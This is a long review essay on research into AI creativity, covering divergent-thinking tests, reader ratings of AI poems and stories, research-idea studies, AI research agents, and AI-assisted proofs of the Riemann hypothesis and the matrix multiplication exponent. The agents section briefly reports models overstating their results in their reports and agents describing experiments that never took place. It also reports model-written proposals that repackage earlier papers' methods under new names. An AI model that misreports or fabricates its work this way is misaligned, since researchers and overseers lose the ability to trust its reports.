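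The team also asked people and models to pick the most creative of 12 ideas. GPT-4o chose worse than people did. The paper's discussion extends that finding to GPT-4, but the difference between GPT-4 and people was not statistically significant (p = 0.060).

In *Artificial Intelligence and the creative process*, Byrge, Guzik and Gilde (2025) went beyond lists of ideas by entering three GPT-4o submissions in an international school competition. Teams received an open-ended scenario about how AI will affect work and daily life. They had to identify challenges, choose an underlying problem, propose solutions, rank them and write an action plan of up to 1,000 words. Trained evaluators scored the three entries alongside those of 68 teams from grades 7 to 9, without knowing that any came from a machine.

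One GPT-4o entry received the highest overall average and another the third highest. The three entries averaged 50.8 points out of 60, against 29.4 for the student teams, and scored clearly higher on effectiveness, impact, humaneness and the action plan. They also averaged 7.56 out of 10 on "creative strength", against 4.98 for the student teams, but this difference was not significant in the researchers' main statistical test (p = 0.064).

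Byrge and colleagues say that GPT-4o only matched the students on creative strength and see this as a possible weakness of language models, but that reading is doubtful. The gap of 2.58 points is more than one standard deviation, three entries are too few to measure it well, and another test in the same paper gives p = 0.011. GPT-4o's high scores also call for some caution, because the students were young teenagers, and a model that can write a fluent 1,000-word plan has an advantage over them that has little to do with ideas.

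### Newer models on the same task

AUT scores show little clear progress since GPT-4. In March 2025 Haase and colleagues asked 14 models, among them GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a version of DeepSeek R1, for uses of common objects. They scored the answers automatically and compared them with those of the 151 people in the Arkansas study. Every model beat the average person, with average percentiles between 66 and 78. Only 3 of 1,061 responses reached the level of the top 10% of people, and GPT-4o did not score significantly higher than GPT-4 had two years earlier. In *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?*, Domanti, Agnoli and colleagues (2026) divided 81 psychology students into a more creative and a less creative group. GPT-4o's ideas were more original than those of the less creative group but less original than those of the more creative group.

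Scores for single answers may miss a growing similarity between different models' answers. Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, gave the AUT to 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. The average semantic distance between answers from different companies' models fell from about 0.50 among the earliest models to below 0.40 among the latest.

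Moon, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots*, compared 240 people's uses for a brick with those of 66 models. People whose ideas lay outside the common clusters got higher marks from an automatic originality scorer, but the models showed no such link, so a model could earn a high mark for ideas close to those of other models. The Torrance tests have a similar weakness because scorers compare each answer with what people usually write. If all eight GPT-4 submissions had contained the same unusual idea, each could have received credit for it.

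### Test answers in the training data

Language models learn from text that includes published research on creativity tests. In 2022, Stevenson and colleagues gave GPT-3 some classic insight puzzles and the Remote Associates Test, which asks for a word that links three others, such as "cake" for "cream", "baking" and "wedding". Some of the answers seemed to come word for word from journal articles or manuals.

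Language models could easily have seen the AUT in training, because researchers have used it for more than half a century, often with the same few objects, and some, including the Amsterdam and Arkansas teams, have put the answers online. Ryan Burnell of the Alan Turing Institute raised this problem in MIT Technology Review's *AI just beat a human test for creativity* (2023), commenting on a study in which chatbots scored higher on average than 256 people. He thought it very plausible that a model was "just drawing on things it's seen in its training data". Haase and colleagues suspect the same, because their 14 models performed about equally well on the AUT but very differently on the less common ten-word test.

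Guzik and colleagues chose the Torrance tests partly because the prompts are commercially protected. They argue that ChatGPT had therefore probably not been trained on them and had to generate its answers rather than recall them. The claim is firmer in the university's news release, where Shimek reports Guzik as saying that ChatGPT couldn't "cheat".

Because the test is protected, GPT-4 is unlikely to have memorised answers to the exact prompts, but the type of question may still be familiar. One of the six activities is an ordinary AUT with an undisclosed object, and a model's training data may include many lists of clever uses for household items. Recall is a less convincing explanation for GPT-4's very large lead in originality on Just Suppose, because that activity starts from far-fetched events, for which ready-made answers should be scarce.

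People also rely on memory. Someone who suggests using a brick as a doorstop has probably seen one holding a door open. But a person has only a few minutes and whatever comes to mind, while a model may have been trained on thousands of other people's answers to the same question. Outsiders cannot search OpenAI's training text for such answers, but they could compare a model's lead over people on familiar objects with its lead on objects that have never been used in a published test. A much smaller lead on the new objects would suggest that the model was relying on memory.

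## Stories and poems judged by readers

When most people praise a writer's creativity, they mean stories or poems rather than a list of uses for a brick. Semantic distance is little help in judging a whole story, so researchers ask people to read and rate it. The ratings depend heavily on who the readers are. Readers without literary training often like a model's writing as much as human work, or more. Professional writers and writing teachers have been harder to please, although that began to change in 2025, when researchers trained models on the books of individual authors.

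### Imitations of ten poets

In 2024 Brian Porter and Edouard Machery published the best-known study of this kind, *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*. They chose five fairly short and not very famous poems by each of ten poets, among them Chaucer, Shakespeare, Walt Whitman, T. S. Eliot and Dorothea Lasky. They asked ChatGPT-3.5 for short poems in the style of each poet and kept the first five, however good or bad. In one experiment, each participant saw five poems by a named poet and five imitations, and tried to tell which were which. Davis (2024) reports in *ChatGPT’s Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* that participants did slightly worse than chance.

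In the other experiment, 696 people rated ten of the hundred poems from 1 to 7 on 14 qualities, such as beauty, rhythm and originality. Some read that a named poet had written each poem, some read that an AI program had, and 230 received no information about the author. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reanalysed the ratings from these 230 people. ChatGPT's poems scored 5.30 on average and the human poems 4.18.

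A lead of more than one point on a seven-point scale is large, but it comes from only five poems on each side. The human poems were by Chaucer, Shakespeare, Emily Dickinson, Eliot and Lasky, while ChatGPT's imitated the other five poets, so no reader rated a poet against an imitation of that poet. More readers would have made the averages for these ten poems more precise, but would not have shown whether the result holds for other poems. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, suspects that the choice of poets mattered. He writes that, with the possible exception of Chaucer, they did not particularly aim at mass appeal, and that readers might have rated Longfellow, Kipling or Robert Frost higher.

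Porter and Machery think readers preferred ChatGPT's poems partly because they are easier to understand. When participants in the sorting experiment explained their guesses, they used phrases like "doesn't make sense" more often about the human poems. Of these participants, 90.4% read poetry a few times a year or less, and two-thirds were not at all familiar with the poet they had been given. Those who reported more experience guessed no better, though there were few of them to compare.

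Davis accepts this explanation but objects to the word "indistinguishable". Nearly all of ChatGPT's poems have a regular metre, and most consist of four-line stanzas with simple rhymes. He tried a rule that attributes a poem to ChatGPT if it is a Shakespearean sonnet, a single couplet, or a set of four-line stanzas that rhyme AABB or ABAB. The rule correctly classified 43 of the 49 ChatGPT poems he counted and 44 of the 50 human ones. Five of the six human poems it misclassified were Shakespeare sonnets. Davis devised the rule after studying the collection, so it probably fits these poems better than new ones, but Porter and Machery's readers still missed clear differences between the two groups.

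Davis counted 49 poems rather than 50 because ChatGPT did not write one of them. When the researchers asked for a poem in the style of Chaucer, the model reproduced the opening of the *Canterbury Tales* with a few lines missing. One of its Byron imitations begins with a line by Byron, and one of its Dickinson imitations begins with a stanza by Dickinson. The study's scoring would have marked participants wrong for correctly attributing these lines to a human.

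Researchers have since given the sorting task to better-read judges, who did no better. *Creating a digital poet* (2026) describes a test in which 32 humanities students and 18 graduates each read six poems, three by established poets and three by a model that had gone through a poetry workshop. The participants called 54% of the human poems human, and 52% of the model's. Overall, 153 of their 300 answers were correct, or 51%. *Characterizing Human-Likeness in AI Generated Poetry* (2026) reports on 16 judges who knew English poetry and had experience of AI writing. They correctly identified 45% of the machine-written poems and 42.5% of the human ones, so they called machine-written poems human more often than they did poems by people.

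That paper concludes that generative AI has reached "absolute stylistic balance" with human poets, a claim that goes well beyond its data. The judges guessed who had written each poem, and Davis's rule shows that they could guess badly even if the styles differed greatly.

### Short stories and the general public

Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University ran a similar test with fiction, published in 2026 in *Judgment and Decision Making*. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, 1,682 adults each read one of six short stories. Humans wrote three of the stories, and ChatGPT wrote the other three on comparable themes. The researchers told each participant that a human or an AI had written the story, sometimes falsely. Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers’ tastes* (2026) reports that readers rated ChatGPT's stories 6% higher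 for quality and 8% higher for engagement. Readers also rated a story higher when they thought a human had written it.

Time's *We Want to Love Human Storytelling, But AI Is Simply More Engaging* (2026) turned this into a general claim about AI and human storytelling. The measured 6% lead is modest. If the human stories averaged 5 on a seven-point scale, ChatGPT's would average 5.3. With three stories on each side, one dull human story or one unusually good ChatGPT story could account for a gap of that size.

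In *Bot or not*, a preprint of the work, Sears and Weisberg also had 905 people read a story of each kind and guess where each came from. The readers did no better than chance. People who said they knew a lot about AI guessed better than others, but people who said they knew a lot about fiction did not.

The fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence and three other established fantasy authors each wrote a story of about 350 words, and Lawrence asked the readers of his blog to rate these alongside four stories by ChatGPT. He had run a similar contest two years earlier and concluded that humans still had the edge, according to Brandywine Books' *Fiction Throwdown*. This time the readers preferred ChatGPT's stories and could not reliably tell them from the human ones. "I hate that AI can do this," Lawrence said, according to PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories*.

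Lawrence's contest is informative because the human authors were professionals, but it is not a controlled experiment. Anyone could take part, and people who follow a fantasy author's blog may judge stories differently from other readers. A 350-word story also leaves little room for a plot to become incoherent or a character to become repetitive, and novelists may be at a disadvantage writing one.

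Other comparisons have favored human writing. *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025), a study of Czech poetry, describes earlier research in which participants found AI-written continuations less well-written, less inspiring and less interesting than human ones.

### Professional writers as judges

In 2023, experts in creative writing judged models to be far behind professional authors. *Art or Artifice?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues, 2023) started from the Consensual Assessment Technique, a method from psychology based on the idea that the best measure of a work's creativity is the collective judgment of experts in its field. The team asked eight people with a background in creative writing how to measure a short story's creativity under the Torrance tests' four headings of fluency, flexibility, originality and elaboration. The team then turned their suggestions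 into 14 yes-or-no questions, called the Torrance Test of Creative Writing.

They then collected 48 stories, averaging 1,400 words. Professionals had written 12 of them, and ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 each wrote another version of all 12 plots. Ten other experts, including professors, literary agents and students on Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes in fiction, applied the checklist and explained each answer in writing. Three of them answered all 14 questions for each story, giving 2,016 answers in total.

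The professionals' stories passed 84.7% of the tests, or about 12 of the 14. Claude's stories, the best of the machine-written ones, passed 30%, and ChatGPT's passed 9%. GPT-4 did best of the three models on the originality tests, while Claude did better in the other three categories.

Experts often disagree about fiction, so Chakrabarty and colleagues measured how far these ones agreed. They used Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for the agreement that would arise by chance:

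κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means that the judges agree no more than chance would produce, and 1 means that they always agree. The average over the 14 tests was 0.41, which means that the experts agreed on about 70% of the answers if chance alone would make them agree on half. That agreement is only moderate, so a single answer about a single story is weak evidence. The experts agreed better on how many tests a story passed in total, with a correlation of 0.69. Their disagreements cannot explain a gap between passing twelve tests and passing four.

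Chakrabarty and colleagues also had practical reasons for avoiding ordinary online raters. They cite a study in which English teachers could tell model-written text from human writing, while paid workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing site struggled to. They also cite an estimate that 33–46% of such workers use language models to do their tasks. If that applies to studies of fiction, models may have helped produce some of the "human" ratings.

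These results are dated, since all three models are several generations old. Even in 2023, though, Gómez-Rodríguez and Williams got a much more favourable result for the models. In *A Confederacy of Models*, they asked models and human writers for a story about an epic fight between a pterodactyl and Ignatius J. Reilly, the main character of John Kennedy Toole's comic novel *A Confederacy of Dunces*. They chose this scenario because the models' training text was unlikely to contain such a story, so the models would have to invent one. People then rated the stories for fluency, style, originality, humour and other qualities.

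In *The Unlikely Duel*, a summary of the work, Gómez-Rodríguez (2024) reports that some of the best commercial models matched or slightly outperformed the human writers on most of these qualities, while open-source models lagged behind. The humans kept a narrow lead in originality, and only the top three models handled humour at a human-like level.

The two studies differ in their human writers, prompts and marking schemes, and any of these could explain the disagreement. A story that falls just short fails a yes-or-no test but can still earn partial credit for competent prose on a rating scale. The studies agree to some extent on where the models were weakest. Even where the models did well overall, the human writers did better on originality.

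### Models trained on one author's books

The clearest evidence that the choice of judges matters comes from a study that used both expert and general readers. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), MFA-trained writers and three models, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 award-winning authors, including Nobel laureates and Booker Prize winners. Twenty-eight MFA-trained readers and a group of college-educated general readers then compared the passages in pairs, without knowing who or what had written them.

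*When AI learns authors’ voice, even experts prefer it*, from the University of Michigan School of Information, reports that when the models had only a prompt to work from, the experts thought that people wrote better, while many of the general readers preferred the AI versions. A study that recruited only one of these groups would have missed the disagreement, and its result would have depended on which group it chose.

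The team then fine-tuned the models, training them further on the author's own books. After that, both groups preferred the AI passages for both quality and faithfulness to the author's style. The general readers still favoured the AI by a wider margin, and the difference between the groups was clearer for quality (p < 0.0001) than for faithfulness (p = 0.021). Experts therefore do not always prefer human writing, although Tuhin Chakrabarty's earlier study might have suggested that they do.

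The comparison is a limited test of creativity. The passages are short, and the human writers were imitating someone else, although their training had presumably prepared them to write in their own voice. A faithful imitation also need not contain anything new. The study mainly concerned copyright law, where American courts consider whether copying a work harms the market for it, and the results are strong evidence on that question. They also show that a model can produce prose that readers value, which is half of the standard definition of creativity, but they provide much less evidence about novelty, the other half.

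### Easy reading and machine style

Ordinary readers have a good claim to be the right judges, since stories are mostly written for them. Even Davis, who thinks the real Whitman poem in Porter and Machery's collection "incomparably the better poem" than its imitation, grants that someone may reasonably prefer the cheerful, shallow one. But online experiments favour easy texts. Porter and Machery point out that the human poems reward in-depth study, which non-expert readers may lack the time or interest for. Someone who reads ten poems once each and rates them all on 14 scales will probably give higher ratings to poems that are clear at first sight.

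This problem is much older than AI. In *Practical Criticism* (1929), the critic I. A. Richards reported giving his students thirteen poems without the authors' names. Davis quotes George Orwell's account of the book, in which the students praise a bombastic poem by Alfred Noyes and are cool towards a sonnet by John Donne, though Donne is generally considered the greater poet. Readers' preferences after seeing a poem once, with no context, are weak evidence of its literary quality, whether a person or a machine wrote it.

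Experts may also be biased against text they recognise as machine-written, marking it down for habits they would forgive in a human. The fine-tuning study is consistent with this. Programs that detect AI-written text flagged 97% of the passages that the models wrote from a prompt but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones, and the experts also judged the AI passages more favourably after fine-tuning.

But the same figures also fit the simpler explanation that fine-tuning made the writing better. The habits that make a model's writing recognisable may be real faults. Researchers from the University of Maryland and Google DeepMind studied more than 50,000 AI-generated short stories. According to 404 Media's *AI Fiction Is Easy to Detect Because It's Stupid and Bad*, the AI stories over-explained their themes and favoured tidy, single-thread plots, while human stories gave their protagonists more morally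 ambiguous choices and handled time in more complex ways. An editor who marks a story down for explaining its own moral is making an ordinary literary judgment, even if she also recognises from it that a model wrote the story.

Experts do not always recognise machine writing, either. The 16 judges who knew both poetry and AI writing did badly at telling which poems were machine-written, and in Sears and Weisberg's experiment, knowledge of AI helped people guess but knowledge of fiction did not. Recognition is therefore a less convincing explanation for short poems than for stories of 1,400 words, in which a model's habits have far more room to appear.

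Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving experts human-written stories with tidy plots and over-explained themes. If the experts rated these as harshly as they rate a model's stories, they would be objecting to the writing itself, while kinder ratings would mean that suspicion of machines is part of their verdict.

### The effect of an author's name

Readers treat a text differently when told that an AI wrote it. In a 2024 study, people thought ChatGPT's stories were nearly as good as human ones, but they rated a story poorly if they were told it was by AI, even when a person had written it (University of Florida, *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI*, 2024). Dolan (2026), in *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*, reports the same effect across 16 experiments with 27,491 participants and says it was very hard to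 overcome.

The penalty for an AI label can be large enough to reverse a comparison. Suppose readers who don't know who wrote the stories would give a ChatGPT story 5.3 and a human story 5.0, and the label "written by AI" lowers a story's score by half a point. With honest labels, the ChatGPT story would score 4.8 and appear worse. Surveys in which people say they dislike AI fiction, and tests in which they know which stories are by AI, are therefore poor evidence about the quality of the text.

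Labeling a story as AI-written seems to affect what people say about it more than what they do with it. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) gave 654 people a short story labeled as either human-written or AI-written, and measured how much they would pay and how much work they would do to finish reading it. People rated the story lower when it had the AI label, but they spent just as long reading it and were willing to pay and work just as much to read the rest.

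A human label can also include more than the fact that a human wrote the text. In Porter and Machery's experiment, one group saw a well-known poet's name above each poem, and another saw "written by an AI program". Some of the difference between their ratings may reflect the fame of poets such as Shakespeare rather than a general preference for human authors.

### Blind reading

To avoid these effects, researchers usually hide the author, as most of the studies above did for at least some readers. But readers who get no label may still guess who wrote the text. Porter and Machery's consent page described the study as being about perceptions of authorship, and readers in the unlabelled group had to say after each poem whether a human or an AI had written it. By the second poem at the latest, they knew that some of the poems might be by an AI.

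Chen and colleagues found that readers were 11.5 percentage points more likely to call a poem human for each additional point they gave it, whether ChatGPT or a person had written it. In a much larger set of responses to pictures, 9,152 people were 22.1 percentage points more likely to call a picture human-made if it was their favourite. Among those with the lowest opinion of AI art, 37% chose an AI-made favourite and believed that a person had made it.

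The link between enjoying a poem and believing that a person wrote it could work in either direction. Readers may conclude that a poem that moves them must be by a person, or they may enjoy it more because they suspect it is. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which it made no difference whether people rated an image first or guessed its source first, so the order of the questions does not explain the link. If suspecting that a machine wrote a text lowers enjoyment, text that sounds machine-written gets lower ratings even in a blind test, and a model that avoids the usual signs gains an advantage beyond the quality of its writing. Researchers could reduce the problem by not mentioning AI until all the ratings are in.

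Blind reading doesn't correct for how the texts were chosen. Farrell (2026), in *Do readers prefer AI-generated Italian short stories?*, had 20 people read two stories by ChatGPT-4o and one by the novelist Alberto Moravia without knowing who had written them. A single story cannot represent Moravia's work, let alone Italian fiction. Blind reading also doesn't help if someone picked out the model's best poems beforehand, as has happened in research on haiku.

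Blind readers also cannot easily judge whether a text is new. They can say whether a poem pleases or surprises them, but readers of ChatGPT's "Chaucer" would not have known it was the opening of the *Canterbury Tales* unless they recognised it.

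## Research ideas and mathematical proofs

Novelty is easier to check in a research idea than in a poem, because researchers can search the published literature for an earlier version. Judging a mathematical proof depends even less on opinion, because a computer can check it. Experts have found many research ideas from language models to be less original than they first appeared, but models have also proved theorems that mathematicians had tried and failed to prove for decades.

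### Ideas from 49 researchers and from Claude

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, ran the first large comparison between a language model and working researchers. They recruited 49 specialists in natural language processing, most of them doctoral students with several published papers. Each had ten days to propose one project on prompting, or how to word a model's instructions, within a topic such as factual accuracy or social bias. They earned $300 each, with a $1,000 bonus for the five best proposals.

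The machine ideas came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic. For each topic, Claude searched an academic database for up to 120 related papers and then wrote 4,000 short ideas. A filter for near-duplicates left only about 200. Claude expanded these into full proposals and ranked them in a five-round tournament, comparing two at a time. In an earlier test of this ranking method on old conference submissions, Claude picked the accepted paper over a rejected one 71.4% of the time.

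The top-ranked proposals went to the reviewers, along with a separate set that Si had picked by hand from Claude's output. To hide the source, a model rewrote every proposal in the same style. In a small trial, experts then correctly identified whether an idea came from Claude or a person only half the time, no better than guessing. Seventy-nine researchers wrote 298 reviews.

Claude's top-ranked ideas averaged 5.64 out of 10 for novelty, compared with 4.84 for the researchers' ideas, an effect size of about 0.45. The researchers' ideas scored slightly higher on feasibility (6.61 against 6.34) and Claude's scored slightly higher overall (4.85 against 4.68), but chance could explain both differences.

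The people in this study probably didn't produce their best ideas. They spent 5.5 hours on average, and 37 of the 49 thought of their idea only after joining. When Si's team asked them to rank it among ideas they had worked on, they placed it in the top 43% on average, so the study compared ideas Claude had picked from a large pool with fairly ordinary ideas from good researchers. The reviewers also agreed with one another only slightly more than expected by chance. When the team had half the reviewers sort ideas into the best and worst quarters and checked the sorting against the other half, the two matched 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

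### A hundred hours of work on each idea

A novel proposal has little value if the project fails. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) therefore had 43 researchers carry out ideas from the first study, 24 from Claude and 19 from people. They assigned the ideas at random within each researcher's preferred topics and did not reveal the source. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours running experiments and writing a short paper. Fifty-eight reviewers then scored the results, also without knowing the source of the ideas.

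| Average score out of 10 | People's ideas, as proposals | People's ideas, carried out | Claude's ideas, as proposals | Claude's ideas, carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Claude's ideas lost their whole lead once reviewers judged the finished projects. The ideas had hardly changed, because the researchers could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. Carrying out an idea doesn't make it less original, so the first reviewers had probably overrated Claude's. The reviewers' comments support this. Reviewers of the proposals often assumed that a method would work and praised what it would then achieve, while reviewers of the finished projects could see when it barely beat a simple alternative or when the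 comparison with earlier methods was missing.

Several of Claude's proposals also called for native speakers or other experts to rate a model's answers. This impressed the first reviewers, but in six projects the researchers used automatic scoring instead to save time and money. Si and colleagues repeated the analysis without those six projects and got the same result.

People's ideas finished ahead on every measure in the table, but 43 projects are too few to rule out chance. The lead becomes significant on most measures if each of the 181 reviews counts separately, but the four or five reviews of each project are not independent, so counting by project is safer. There is stronger evidence that the scores of Claude's ideas dropped further, with novelty falling by 1.05 points against 0.01 for people's ideas (p = 0.025). Researchers spent less time on Claude's ideas, 94 hours against 113,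 which might have hurt effectiveness. But reviewers rated the code of both groups as equally good, and shorter hours are unlikely to explain a fall in novelty.

### Looking for the source

The first reviewers might also have overrated Claude's ideas because they did not recognise their sources. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, tested this by telling 13 experts to assume that each document contained copied material and to find the original. The experts examined 50 machine-written documents. Gupta and Pruthi generated 36 of them with the code from Si's study, four were examples that Si's team had published, and ten were papers by The AI Scientist, a 2024 system that writes complete papers on machine learning.

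The experts scored each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (its method matched one or two earlier papers step by step). A 4 meant that much of the method combined two or three earlier works. Gupta and Pruthi counted scores of 4 and 5 as plagiarism and wrote to the earlier papers' authors to check. They confirmed 12 cases, or 24% of the documents. Six more cases, whose authors the team could not reach, would bring the total to 36%.

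One confirmed case was a proposal called "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", one of the four examples from Si's study. It describes a way to estimate how uncertain a model's answers are. Each part of the proposal corresponds to a part of a paper published in 2023, but the names are different. For instance, the earlier paper's "weighted adjacency matrix" is called a "resonance graph" in the proposal.

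The experts examined no human proposals, so their findings don't show that Claude's ideas are less original than people's. Researchers reinvent existing methods too. In Si's first study, 80 of the 298 reviews linked to a published paper to argue that a proposal was not new, and people had written many of those proposals. Experts who expect plagiarism may also see too much of it. In four cases, the people who wrote the supposed source lowered the score by two points or more, and the 24% figure already reflects those corrections. But the experts had limited time to search, which would make the figure too low.

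Software often missed this kind of copying. Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise 480 published papers as new proposals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o recognised the copying in about 89% of cases when given the original paper. When they had to find the original in an academic database, Claude detected 51% of cases and GPT-4o 69%. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, detected none of the 36 proposals it was given.

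These figures weaken a common defence of machine research. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) answers critics who call the results trivial by asking why the agents' literature searches did not find those results already published. The searches did identify some results as known, and the researchers set those aside. This was a sensible precaution, but an empty search result is weak evidence of novelty if the search misses a third or a half of the sources it should find. Agents in 2026 probably search better than the models Gupta and Pruthi tested.

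### Agents that run whole projects

By 2026 researchers were asking models to carry out research as well as propose ideas. Agents, which are models that can use tools, can write code, run experiments and write up the results over many steps with little supervision.

*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes the largest trial, in which 35 human laboratories let 936 AI agents share a preprint server and a chat system for twelve weeks. The agents wrote 936 studies and reviewed one another's work. People chose the topics and budgets but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. Times Higher Education (2026) reported the result under the headline *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work*.

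In one of the two comparisons behind the headline, two of Google's Gemini models rated 202 agent papers and 202 matched human preprints without seeing the authors' names. On a ten-point scale, the agent papers scored about two points higher for rigour and 0.39 points lower for novelty. The novelty gap is small, and there is good reason to distrust the judges. The same project tested 21 setups in which a model judged papers from the text alone, and according to Maier every one failed a simple check using text with its words scrambled. Si's team had also found that Claude judged research ideas poorly, matching the experts' sorting only 53.3% of the time.

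The other comparison, on continual learning, shows a much larger gap. Continual learning is the problem of teaching a model new things without erasing what it learned before. Of 166 human papers, 90% introduced something new, such as a method or a benchmark, compared with 20% of 125 agent studies. The human papers proposed a fix that beat the strongest existing method in 76% of cases, and the agents did so in 11%. However, the human papers had all been accepted at leading conferences, whose reviewers tend to reject work without a new method or a good result, while the agent studies had not been filtered this way. The agents also earned as much credit for negative results as for positive ones, so they had less reason to look for a fix. Selection and incentives must account for some of the difference, and a comparison with rejected human papers would show how much.

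*Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) reports a test on a larger scale, in which scientists were invited to rate ideas that models had derived from the scientists' own papers. The invitations covered 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, and 6,749 scientists replied, about one for every 18 preprints. Older kinds of model produced a narrow set of similar ideas. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, covered a wider range, so the repetition in Claude's 4,000 ideas may be partly a limitation of that generation of models. But no model proposed, unprompted, that an effect does not exist, which scientists do more freely.

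The same survey found that scientists favoured ideas that resembled their own and cared more about whether an idea was probably true than about whether it was new. Expert ratings could therefore give an original idea a poor score, whether it came from a person or a model.

A measurable goal avoids this problem. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI published *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, which tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 2%, and both overstated their results in their reports. Two newer models came closer, but they already knew about the human method, so their results cannot show that they could have invented it.

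*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on two questions from unpublished research, so the answers were not in the models' training text. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, and the researchers may have been strict in judging rival work on their own questions.

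Nine AI agents submitted 135 papers on questions from American national laboratories, and none met the experts' requirements, according to Le Fil IA's *Neuf agents d'IA testés en recherche autonome sur des questions ouvertes* (2026), a machine-written French summary of a report in The Decoder. It adds that 114 papers failed an integrity check and that several agents described experiments that had never taken place. GPT-6 Astra, one of the strongest models then available, did best.

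*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* offers two replies to results like these. First, agents are strong at some tasks and weak at similar ones, so failure on one problem is little evidence of how they will do on the next. Second, agents shouldn't be compared with the best scientist in a field, since most published research consists of modest steps. Both points are fair, and the second applies equally to people. But the Epoch test required one modest step, an improvement that human researchers had already shown to be possible.

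### Two theorems

The evidence from mathematics is very different. According to Plus Maths' *AI versus mathematics?*, it became clear from around mid-May 2026 that AI could solve some of the hardest open problems in mathematics, and the most famous results came in November.

In 1859 the German mathematician Bernhard Riemann proposed the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns prime numbers. A formula estimates how many primes lie below any given number. For one million, the estimate is about 78,628, and the true count is 78,498. An equivalent form of the hypothesis is that the formula's error never grows much faster than the square root of the number. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made the hypothesis one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

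Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with Claude. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) recounts that Alpöge posted a four-page announcement on 20 November and, the same day, published the full proof as 17 million lines of Lean. Lean is a language for writing proofs and a program that checks every step against the rules of logic.

The other problem is how fast a computer can multiply two n×n matrices, which are square tables of numbers with n rows and n columns. The method taught in schools takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A large matrix can be split into quarters, and each quarter split again, so the saving repeats at every level and the exponent drops from 3 to log₂ 7, or about 2.81. Decades of further work brought the exponent down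 to about 2.37, and many researchers expected the lowest possible value to be 2.

OpenAI proved in November 2026 that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. Maier gives the history in another article, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (November 2026). OpenAI published the faster method in October, and outside researchers then proved independently that it works. The November paper, which a model also generated, adds that no method can do better. For tables with 1,000 rows, n³ is a billion and n to the power 9/4 is about 5.6 million, but the exponent leaves out constant factors that can make such methods useless in practice.

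### What the check settles

A checked proof is correct whether or not readers like it, so it avoids the doubts about ratings of stories and research proposals. Many of the ideas in Si's study sounded convincing but turned out to be wrong, which cannot happen with a checked proof.

The proof is also H-creative in Boden's sense, meaning new in all of human history. A model might solve an obscure problem by repeating a forgotten paper, as some of the proposals in Gupta and Pruthi's study repeated published work, but that explanation is not credible for a question that mathematicians had worked on for 167 years. The proof may well combine known techniques, but so do human proofs. It also meets the other half of the standard definition, fitness for purpose, because a proof must be valid to count as one.

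Lean checks only what someone has written in Lean, so people still have to confirm that the formal statement is the one they meant. Torres (2026), in *No. 036*, points out a gap between the theorem in OpenAI's matrix multiplication paper and the Lean version, though Maier reports that the Lean version does include the exponent.

A proof can be checked without being understood. Reading the Riemann proof at one line per second, eight hours a day, would take about 590 days. Torres reports that mathematicians have organised a joint project to extract a readable argument from a checked proof that nobody yet understands. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) opens with a remark by the mathematician Bill Thurston: "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves." On that view, a proof that no one can follow is only part of the job, and its creative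 value depends on what people can learn from it.

### What it leaves open

A correct proof doesn't show how often the model failed before producing it. If a model solves one famous problem after failing at hundreds of others, the theorem is still true, but the model is much less reliable at mathematics than the success suggests.

Trial and error helps language models prove theorems, but it cannot be the whole explanation, though some critics would say it is. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) explains that mathematics suits machines because a computer can check a candidate answer with very little computation, so a system can generate and test huge numbers of them. But blind search would never finish. If a proof took 50 steps and there were only ten plausible moves at each, there would be 10⁵⁰ possible sequences. A model that finds the right one must be choosing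 its moves well, and that is a large part of what people admire in a mathematician.

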